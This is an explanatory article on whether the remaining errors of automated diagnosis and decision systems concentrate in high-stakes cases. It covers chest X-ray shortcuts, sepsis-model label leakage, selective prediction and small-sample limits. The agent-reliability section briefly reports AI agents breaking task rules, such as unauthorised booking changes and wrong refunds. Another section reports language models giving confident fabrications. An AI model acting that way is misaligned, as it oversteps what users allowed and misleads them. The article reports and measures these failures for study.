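# Do the remaining errors of automated professional work concentrate in the highest-stakes cases?

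## What it means for errors to concentrate in high-stakes cases

Automated professional work is work in which an AI system makes a decision that a trained person would otherwise make, such as whether a chest X-ray is normal, which documents in a lawsuit are relevant, or which security alerts deserve attention. People usually summarize such a system's performance by its aggregate accuracy, the share of cases it decides correctly. A wrong answer about a harmless cyst lowers this figure as much as a wrong answer about a tumour. Even a very accurate system makes some residual errors, the mistakes that remain once it is good enough to use.

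The stakes of a case are the harm that follows if the system decides it wrongly. A system that is right 95 or 99 percent of the time may be safe or dangerous, depending on the stakes of the cases it gets wrong. Researchers in medicine, law and computer security have tried to find out which cases those are, but their results are hard to compare without an agreed definition of "concentrate".

### Three claims and an identity

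The claim that errors concentrate in high-stakes cases may mean that the error rate is higher in those cases, that most errors occur in them, or that most of the harm comes from them. If high-stakes cases are a minority but contain most of the errors, they must also have a higher error rate and account for most of the harm. But they can have a higher error rate, or account for most of the harm, without containing most of the errors.

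A hypothetical system handles 1,000 cases, 900 of them routine and 100 critical. A wrong decision does 1 unit of harm in a routine case and 50 in a critical one. The system makes 40 errors, so its accuracy is 96 percent regardless of which cases it gets wrong.

| Errors in critical cases | Errors in routine cases | Critical error rate | Routine error rate | Total harm | Share of harm from critical cases |
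|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 4.4% | 40 | 0% |
| 1 | 39 | 1% | 4.3% | 89 | 56% |
| 4 | 36 | 4% | 4% | 236 | 85% |
| 20 | 20 | 20% | 2.2% | 1,020 | 98% |
| 30 | 10 | 30% | 1.1% | 1,510 | 99% |

When errors spread evenly, at 4 percent in each group, total harm is 236 units, and 200 of those come from four critical cases, so harm concentrates even though errors do not. With only one critical error, the system errs less than a quarter as often on critical cases as on routine ones, but critical cases still account for more than half the harm. With 20 errors in each group, the critical error rate is nine times the routine rate, yet a reader of the error list would see an even split. A more accurate system can also do more harm. One that makes only 10 errors, all of them critical, is 99 percent accurate and does 500 units of harm, more than twice as much as the 96 percent accurate system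 whose errors spread evenly.

A short identity covers all of these. Let $S$ be the stakes of a case, and let $W$ be 1 if the system gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S\,W] = \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[W] + \mathrm{Cov}(S, W),$$

or, in words, expected harm per case equals average stakes times the error rate, plus the covariance of stakes and error. This is the definition of covariance, rearranged. The covariance is positive when errors lean toward high-stakes cases, negative when they lean away, and zero when the error rate is the same in both groups. In the example, average stakes are 5.9 and the error rate is 0.04, so the product is 0.236 per case in every row. The covariance is −0.196 when all 40 errors are routine and +0.784 when 20 fall in each group. Aggregate accuracy supplies the error rate and nothing else.

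*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) expresses the same quantity in another way to train models. Minimising expected cost is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error rate on a mix in which each case appears in proportion to its cost. Critical cases are 10 percent of the example but 85 percent of the cost-weighted mix. On that mix, the error rate is 0.7 percent when all the errors are routine, 4 percent when they are spread evenly, and 17 percent when there are 20 in each group. A buyer could ask for this number alongside plain accuracy, although somebody first has to decide that a critical error is 50 times as bad as a routine one. The exact ratio matters less than it may seem to, because with these group sizes and an even spread of errors, critical cases produce most of the harm at any ratio above nine.

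In medical diagnosis, a disease that doctors rarely miss can account for more serious harm than one they often miss. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often American patients with fifteen dangerous diseases get a missed or late diagnosis, and how often serious harm, meaning death or permanent disability, follows. It multiplies the yearly number of cases of each disease by miss rates from clinical studies. The average miss rate across the fifteen was 11.1 percent. Spinal abscess, a pocket of infection near the spinal cord, had the highest, at 62.1 percent, but with only 14,000 cases a year it accounted for about 5,000 serious harms. Heart attack had the lowest miss rate, 1.5 percent, but twice as many serious harms, because there were 1.24 million cases. Stroke accounted for the most serious harms, 94,000,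 followed by sepsis with 79,000 and pneumonia with 68,000, though doctors missed both sepsis and pneumonia less often than average.

These harm figures are rougher than the miss rates because Newman-Toker and colleagues took a general rate of harm per missed diagnosis and scaled it by severity weights from malpractice claims. Their plausible range for sepsis runs from 23,000 to 165,000. All fifteen diseases are dangerous, so the comparison leaves out routine cases. Still, a hospital that wanted to prevent the most harm would start with stroke, even though spinal abscess has the worst miss rate.

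### Why critical cases might be harder, or easier

The argument for a positive covariance starts from how models learn. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, describe a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne, an extremely rare reaction. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. Its training cases were mostly lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and it relied heavily on signs such as positive cultures, which this patient did not have. Azhir and colleagues use the term "average patient fallacy" for the general pattern, in which a model that learns to do well on average favors common presentations and does worse on rare but clinically critical ones.

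They explain that training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error over the training examples, counting each example once. If a rare presentation makes up a share $\pi$ of the examples, they write, its influence on the parameters is at most $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times that of the common ones. For a presentation seen once in a thousand cases, that limit is about a thousandth. As $\pi$ goes to zero, the model approaches the one that training without the rare cases would produce.

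The inequality holds only if an average rare case contributes no more to the gradient than an average common one, and in many kinds of training the examples that a model gets badly wrong contribute more. When training settles at a minimum, the two groups' total contributions cancel, so they are equal in size however small $\pi$ is. Rarity still reduces accuracy, because a few examples give a model little to learn from, and if the same parameters have to serve both groups, the compromise favours the larger. Azhir and colleagues support their case with clinical vignettes rather than an experiment, so the size of the effect remains an empirical question.

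They do propose a way to measure it, the Rare Case Performance Gap:

$$\mathrm{RCPG} = P_{\text{common}} - P_{\text{rare}},$$

where $P$ is any performance score computed separately for each group. One candidate is sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that the system flags. The gap compares common with rare and contains no term for stakes, so a rare nuisance counts as much as a rare killer. For stakes they add a "rarity index", one divided by prevalence, times a score for clinical importance, but they leave the scale of that score open. They also warn of the reverse fallacy, in which a model tuned for exceptional patients gets worse on ordinary ones. Their remedy is to give rare cases extra weight in training on the condition that performance on common cases stays above a set baseline. How much extra weight, they concede, is a political choice that clinicians and patients would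 have to argue out.

The measured gap is large, at least for rare diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the recorded findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Eight small models of the kind a hospital can run on its own computers put the correct disease first about 40 percent of the time when it affected at least 1 person in 100,000. When the disease was rarer, the best of the eight did so 4.6 percent of the time. Much larger models reached 16 to 22 percent on the same ultra-rare group. The drop shrinks to between twofold and sixfold when results are averaged over diseases instead of patients.

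The theory of medical tests suggests the opposite. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) treats a patient's disease as a point on a continuous scale, which a test measures with some error. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A patient whose true level is 7.1 will often test below that cut-off, but a patient at 15 almost never will. Misclassifications are therefore most common near the cut-off, and patients with more advanced disease are further from it. In one of the paper's simulations, with a fifth of the population ill and many people near the threshold, the test caught 85 percent of the sick and cleared 95 percent of the healthy. When the sick and the healthy were well separated on the scale, those figures rose to 98 and 99 percent. If severe disease is also the high-stakes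 disease, the cases the test still misses should be mostly mild, and the covariance between errors and stakes should be negative.

Emergency medicine gives some support to both sides. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) studied 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten emergencies. They counted a potential miss when an emergency department had sent the patient home in the nine days before admission, and subtracted the rate of such visits among comparable people. The resulting rate was 3.2 percent overall. It was highest for the two rarest conditions, spinal abscess (15.6 percent) and meningitis or encephalitis (10.9 percent), and lowest for spontaneous bleeding within the skull (2.1 percent). Among patients with these bleeds, 31.5 percent died within 30 days after a potential miss, compared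 with 37.5 percent of those admitted at once, as one would expect if doctors mostly sent home the milder cases. For heart attack, stroke and two kinds of blood clot, mortality was higher after a potential miss. Mortality doesn't cleanly show whether doctors missed milder or more severe cases, because a late diagnosis can itself cause death.

Both expectations can hold at once, because severity makes it easier to tell that a patient is ill, while familiarity makes it easier to tell which illness they have. Giant cell myocarditis, the subject of one of Azhir and colleagues' vignettes, is a rare inflammation of the heart that can quickly cause both ventricles to fail. A patient in that state is obviously ill, but a system that has learned from ordinary heart attacks and heart failure may still give the wrong diagnosis. The right diagnosis calls for immediate treatment with drugs that suppress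 the immune system.

Stakes, difficulty and rarity therefore need to be measured separately. Difficulty is how often competent people, or models, get a case wrong. Heart attack and spinal abscess are both dangerous, but heart attack is common and, by the estimates of Newman-Toker and colleagues, seldom missed, while spinal abscess is rare and hard to diagnose. Even emergencies that are about equally common can differ in difficulty. The sample of Lin and colleagues contained 1,843 admissions for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, and 1,635 for meningitis or encephalitis, but the miss rate for dissection was no more than 5 percent, less than half the rate for meningitis. Rarity can mean either that few people have a disease or that it seldom appears in the text models learn from. Jiang and colleagues sorted diseases by how many people have them. When they compared diseases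 that appear equally often in text of the sort models learn from, the gap between rarer and less rare diseases hardly changed, though they had too few matched pairs to rule out lack of exposure as the cause.

### How bad a failure is, apart from how often it happens

Apart from the stakes of the case, the mistake itself can be more or less severe. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight (downloadable) language models and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Wang borrowed a formula from earthquake science, in which the number of events of at least a given magnitude falls by a constant factor with each step up the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6 percent of the questions wrong. But on Wang's fit to the more severe errors, each extra point of severity reduces the number of errors at least that severe to about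 22 percent of its previous level for DeepSeek and about 8 percent for Ministral. DeepSeek therefore has a much fatter tail of serious fabrications. With human grading, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly differed in how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased.

The measure is fragile. A coarser grading scale changed the ranking of the models, and predictions of the number of severe errors from errors on easy questions were far too low for most models. A simpler statistic, the share of errors that are severe, correlates only weakly with the slope. The evidence that models differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking. Severity in this sense is also different from stakes, because an invented court ruling gets the same grade whether it would have ended up in a pub quiz or a legal brief.

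Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software, makes a similar separation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored reliability separately from accuracy, under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety has two parts. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a customer's booking. Harm severity looks only at the tasks with a violation and averages how bad the worst one was, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is then

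$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still score well on average. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal.

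However, the safety score is itself an average, so an agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks and an agent with four low-severity ones both score 0.99. The worst outcome counts only four times as much as the mildest, even if it is catastrophic, and a language model did the grading. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the number of violations at each level of severity, which is more useful than the average.

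### Letting the system decide only some cases

An obvious response to dangerous errors is to stop the system from deciding every case. In selective prediction, the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person; declining to decide a case is called abstention. The standard definitions appear in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) restates them. Alongside the predictor $f$ there is a selection function $s$, which equals 1 when the system keeps a case and 0 when it abstains. Then

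$$\text{coverage} = P[s(X)=1], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid s(X)=1].$$

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk should fall as coverage falls, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

Selective risk, like accuracy, doesn't measure how much harm each error causes. Suppose the earlier system, with 20 errors in each group, passes 200 cases to people, who decide all of them correctly. Coverage is then 80 percent, and if those 200 cases include 30 of the 40 errors, selective risk drops from 4 percent to 1.25 percent. The ten remaining errors cause a harm of 10 if all are routine and 500 if all are critical.

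Under Chow's rule, an older principle, a system should abstain when deciding would cause more expected harm than abstaining. Suppose a routine error does one unit of harm, a critical error does 50, and asking a person does half a unit. The system should then decide a routine case itself only if its chance of error is below 50 percent, and a critical case only if that chance is below 1 percent. A single confidence threshold cannot do both, and using two requires the system to know which cases are critical before it decides them.

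Weighting errors by their stakes can lower or raise the share of work a model can keep within a given error rate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) computed the largest such share for models that answer questions about medical images. It sorted question types into three tiers of harm, then counted errors in the top tier nine times as much as errors in the bottom one. On one set of questions, with a tolerated error rate of 20 percent, the weighting roughly halved the share. On another set, the share rose slightly.

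If a system is right on a fraction $p$ of all cases and keeps its answers on a fraction $c$ of them, even a perfect confidence score cannot raise its accuracy on the kept cases above $\min(1, p/c)$, because choosing which answers to keep does not create new correct ones. Jiang and colleagues apply this limit to the ultra-rare diseases in their study. A small model is right on 4.6 percent of those cases, so if it kept only a tenth of its answers, at most 46 percent of them could be right. Only experiments can show whether real confidence scores come close to this limit.

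### A clean record on few cases

High-stakes cases are often scarce, which makes it hard to show that a system handles them well. Suppose a system gets all $n$ critical cases in a test right. If its true error rate on such cases is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* does for adverse events in small trials, gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. This value is the upper 95 percent limit on the true error rate, and drug-safety specialists call the $3/n$ approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and it also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

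In the worked example, the best row of the table has no errors in 100 critical cases and a total harm of 40. The true critical error rate could still be 3 percent, and three critical errors would add 150 units of harm. The agent tests of Rabanser and colleagues have the same problem. Their customer-service benchmark has 26 tasks, so an agent with no serious violations on it could still commit one in roughly 11 percent of similar tasks.

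In tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI, ruling out a 1 percent failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A random sample needs about 3,000 cases to contain 299 critical ones if one case in ten is critical, and about 300,000 if one in a thousand is. Lin and colleagues found only 395 admissions for spinal abscess over four years among a fifth of the patients in traditional Medicare, the American public insurance for older people.

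Testers can deliberately collect critical cases and score them as a separate stratum, a group of cases alike in stakes, difficulty or rarity. This gives them more cases to measure, but the spectrum effect then becomes a problem, because cases from a specialist clinic tend to be clearer than those in ordinary practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that detects 97 percent of bacterial infections among hospital clinic patients but 72 percent in the general population. A separate stratum also requires labels that identify its cases. Without them, the average can hide poor performance on an important subgroup, which researchers call hidden stratification. The reliability of a count of zero failures also depends on follow-up, since a patient whom the system wrongly clears may never return to the same hospital.

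## Collapsed lungs and sepsis: accuracy on patients already being treated

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space around a lung and squeezes it. It can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be faint. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) found that a model for reading chest X-rays recognised pneumothorax much better in patients who already had a drain than in those who did not.

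They called this an example of hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance and danger, but a dataset usually records only the label. Serious disease tends to be less common than mild disease, so they argued that the subgroup with the worst results may also be the one where mistakes do the most harm.

### The chest drain as a shortcut

The model in this study reproduced a published system for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The overall AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Four in five pneumothoraces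 had a drain, so the untreated ones had little influence on the overall figure. The model's positive calls were right 90 percent of the time when there was a drain and 60 percent when there was not.

Training favours any feature that separates the labelled images, even if it has nothing to do with the lung. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 4,758 X-rays, half of which show a pneumothorax. A chest tube appears in 74 percent of that half and in 11 percent of the other. A program that looked only for the tube would be right 81 percent of the time but would miss all 626 patients with an untreated pneumothorax. The untreated cases were not especially small, since tubes were slightly more common among the smallest pneumothoraces (77 percent) than among the largest (71 percent).

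Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. With only a simple classifier added, the six medical models reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.96 for pneumothorax. Li and colleagues compared small pneumothoraces with and without a tube and concluded that the models were using the tube as a shortcut. The same models outlined the collapsed area poorly. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline, none scored above 0.43 before further training, although all scored at least 0.89 for the heart.

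Some models rely on the shortcut more than others. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and text, using the public collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had used. Its average confidence in a pneumothorax was between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients who had one, with or without a drain, and below 0.25 for patients who did not. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

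A commercial system seems to have avoided the problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and found no subgroup in which the system did meaningfully worse. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of more than 0.05 would matter clinically. Each product should therefore be tested for hidden stratification, including the systems that some hospitals use to clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

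The other examples in the 2019 paper point in different directions. A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1 percent of 643 fractures, but it caught only 90.0 percent of subtle fractures and 91.1 percent of cervical fractures, those through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13 percent of the total but, by the paper's counts, about seven of the twelve or so misses. The model missed almost no fractures whose broken ends had moved moderately or severely apart, as the spectrum effect would predict.

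On X-rays of limbs, a model that sorted images into normal and abnormal scored 0.91 overall. It scored 0.98 on images with metal hardware, a small subgroup, and 0.76 on worn joints, a much larger one, partly because the training labels marked only 60 percent of the worn joints as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this failure was unlikely to matter, because worn joints are rarely urgent or surprising. In this case, the errors tended to occur in low-stakes cases.

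### Finding subgroups that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to find a failing subgroup. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups that matter before the test and label the test cases by subgroup, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures. This takes a lot of work and cannot reveal a subgroup that the experts didn't think of. In error auditing, a person searches the model's mistakes for patterns, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains. An auditor can easily overlook a rare pattern, even a dangerous one.

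The third way, algorithmic measurement, uses software to group similar cases and then compares error rates between the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on the model's internal representation of each image. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84 percent of the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17 percent of the high-error cluster. A person looking at the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where the two clusters contained almost the same share of metal hardware.

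Missing labels are still an obstacle. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used drains to test a remedy for shortcuts in the chest X-ray collection CheXpert. CheXpert doesn't record drains, so the researchers first had to train a separate model to detect them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers discarded every X-ray for which its prediction was uncertain.

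*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPRA, a method for checking a model's accuracy on subgroups when group labels are missing. CAPRA estimates attributes such as age band or image quality from the image itself, corrects those estimates using a small labelled sample, and scores the model separately for each predicted group. The researchers also added the predicted groups to five existing training methods that aim to protect weak subgroups. Accuracy in the worst group rose for all five methods on eye and skin images, and for four of the five on chest X-rays. But the highest worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays, 77.7 percent, came from a method without CAPRA, and adding CAPRA to that method lowered it to 74.5 percent. As with schema completion, somebody has to choose the attributes, so CAPRA would find the drain problem only if drains were among them.

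*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays without such a list, by how much fine and coarse detail each contains, which depends partly on the equipment. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, sometimes nearly twice as much. Results were often much worse for images with an unusual mix of detail, though in a few cases they were better. The differences were not readily explained by what the images showed or who the patients were. A hospital could use such a grouping to decide which images to distrust, but would learn little from it about whether those patients were in danger.

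Another approach is to use what doctors knew before the X-ray. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used only written summaries of patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each finding was on the next X-ray. Image models tended to do worse on patients whose history made disease more likely. Wang and colleagues then paired each patient who had a finding with one who did not but whose history suggested the same risk. Models could no longer succeed by guessing the history from the image, and their performance fell substantially. They may have been relying on signs of past illness, but Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that high-risk patients with and without a finding look alike on X-rays.

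Subgroups also overlap, so it is easy to attribute errors to the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model that classified small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue pulls out of its normal pattern, raised the risk of a miss even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Density affected false alarms but had no significant association with misses.

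### A sepsis score that follows the doctor's orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose electronic records cover about half of American patients, built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospitals early. The original version used a fixed formula to calculate a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record every 20 minutes. One of the formula's inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics.

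*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9 percent). The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

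| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of septic patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last row, 5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so an alert at that stage didn't help doctors identify who had it.

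Clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis can raise the score. A nurse or doctor notices that a patient with an infection looks unwell. The doctor orders a lactate measurement and a blood culture, which are common tests when sepsis is possible, and perhaps starts antibiotics. Each order goes into the electronic record, the model reads the record, and the score goes up. Later, the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher looking back at the data sees a high score before the onset of sepsis and counts it as a successful early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. Jenna Wiens, who led the Michigan work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally,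 clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

The timing of the orders fits this account. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Half of the antibiotic orders came at least 55 minutes before that point. When Kamran and colleagues left out only the scores that followed a blood culture order, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Leaving out those that followed an order for fluids, a less specific treatment, lowered AUROC only to 0.61.

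Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. When they moved the cut-off earlier, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model is a fair guide, about 9 points of Epic's 15-point drop came from the harder task of predicting earlier and about 6 from its reliance on what clinicians had done.

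### High scores where the answer adds least

The drain and the blood culture play the same part in the two studies. Each is a trace of a clinician's earlier judgement, and each makes the case easier for a model at the point when its answer has become less useful. If $q$ is the share of truly ill patients whom clinicians have already recognised, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = q \cdot \text{Se}_{\text{recognised}} + (1-q)\cdot \text{Se}_{\text{unrecognised}}.$$

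Suppose $q$ is 80 percent, as in the pneumothorax test set, and a model catches 95 percent of recognised patients and 60 percent of the rest. Out of every 100 ill patients, it flags 88, for an overall sensitivity of 88 percent, but a doctor already knows about 76 of those 88. Of the 12 patients it misses, 8 are patients whom nobody has recognised.

Neither study shows that errors fall on the sickest patients, because neither graded its cases by severity or followed up what happened after a miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues inferred the danger of a miss from general medical knowledge about untreated pneumothorax. Every row of the sepsis study's table covers the same patients, so the comparison shows that the model's good scores came late, but not which patients it performed worst on.

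### Epic's reply and the second version

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had used the same model and reported 44 percent lower odds of dying from sepsis, with antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Both this and the Michigan result could be right, because an alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered tests might still speed up treatment. But the evidence for the improved outcomes is weak. The 44 percent figure matches one in a before-and-after study that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, criticise for identifying sepsis from billing codes. When a hospital starts a campaign against sepsis, staff may diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives were saved.

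Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Unlike the first, it is built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same visits. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Among the patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

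The hospitals in that study were already showing alerts to their staff, and an alert can prompt the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing its alerts to staff. AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the hospital had used to train it, and it did not fall when they left out scores that followed an order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they left out scores that followed the first lactate order. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition showed no significant loss, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.75. The second version looks much better than the first on the Michigan test, but it may still have some of the first version's problem.

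According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the original. TechTarget reported in 2026 that researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, had reviewed published tests of the Epic Sepsis Model and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

The second version's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate it per hospitalisation or per hourly prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the model, without retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations. Scoring each hospitalisation once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers then judged every hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse or doctor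 sees on a shift. AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and that the silence then hides the correct alert that follows.

### What is known about the sickest patients

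The most dangerous form of pneumothorax, tension pneumothorax, appears to be the easiest to detect. In this form, trapped air builds up enough pressure to stop the heart from filling properly. The commercial system that Seah and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, higher than for a simple collapse.

The sepsis results at first seem to show the opposite. Dutta and colleagues sorted emergency patients by how urgently triage nurses thought they needed care. AUROC was 0.95 for less urgent patients, 0.88 for urgent, 0.86 for emergent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention. It was also lower in intensive care than in the emergency department. They attribute this to nearly everyone in intensive care having abnormal vital signs, which makes it harder to tell who has sepsis.

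A model can miss a smaller share of sepsis cases in a group where its AUROC is lower. Tuttle and colleagues report results by age at a single alert threshold. The model flagged 35 percent of the patients under 34 who developed sepsis and 67 percent of those over 69, although its AUROC was 0.87 for the younger group and 0.75 for the older. Older patients generally had higher scores, so the model caught more of their sepsis but also raised far more false alarms, flagging about a third of those without sepsis compared with fewer than 1 percent of the younger group. To learn whether a sepsis model misses the patients most likely to die, researchers would have to report its misses by severity at the threshold the hospital uses.

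Some of those patients are missing from the tests. The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The study's definition of sepsis also requires that a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody ever suspected a patient's sepsis, the study would have recorded the patient as not having it and counted a low score from the model as correct.

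## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) graded how much each miss mattered, for both AI and radiologists, which the pneumothorax and sepsis studies did not do. They studied autonomous reporting, in which software issues the final report on any chest X-ray it classifies as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. This would save a lot of work, because many chest X-rays show nothing important. But if the software misses a tumour, the patient gets a normal report that no radiologist has checked.

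### The Danish comparison

The study used one X-ray from each of 1,961 adults, taken at four Danish hospitals in the first twelve days of January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who could not see the AI's output, labelled 1,231 abnormal and 730 normal. "Normal" included minor changes of no clinical importance.

The AI was Annalise Enterprise CXR, a commercial product that can detect up to 124 findings. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*, its developer considers 39 of them unremarkable. For each image, the developer put the predictions for the other 85 on a common scale and took the highest as the overall score. An image that scores below a chosen threshold counts as normal. With a lower threshold, the software clears fewer abnormal images by mistake, but also fewer normal ones. Plesner and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the AI a sensitivity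 of 99.9, 99 or 98 percent on these images. The same thresholds might give a different sensitivity at another hospital.

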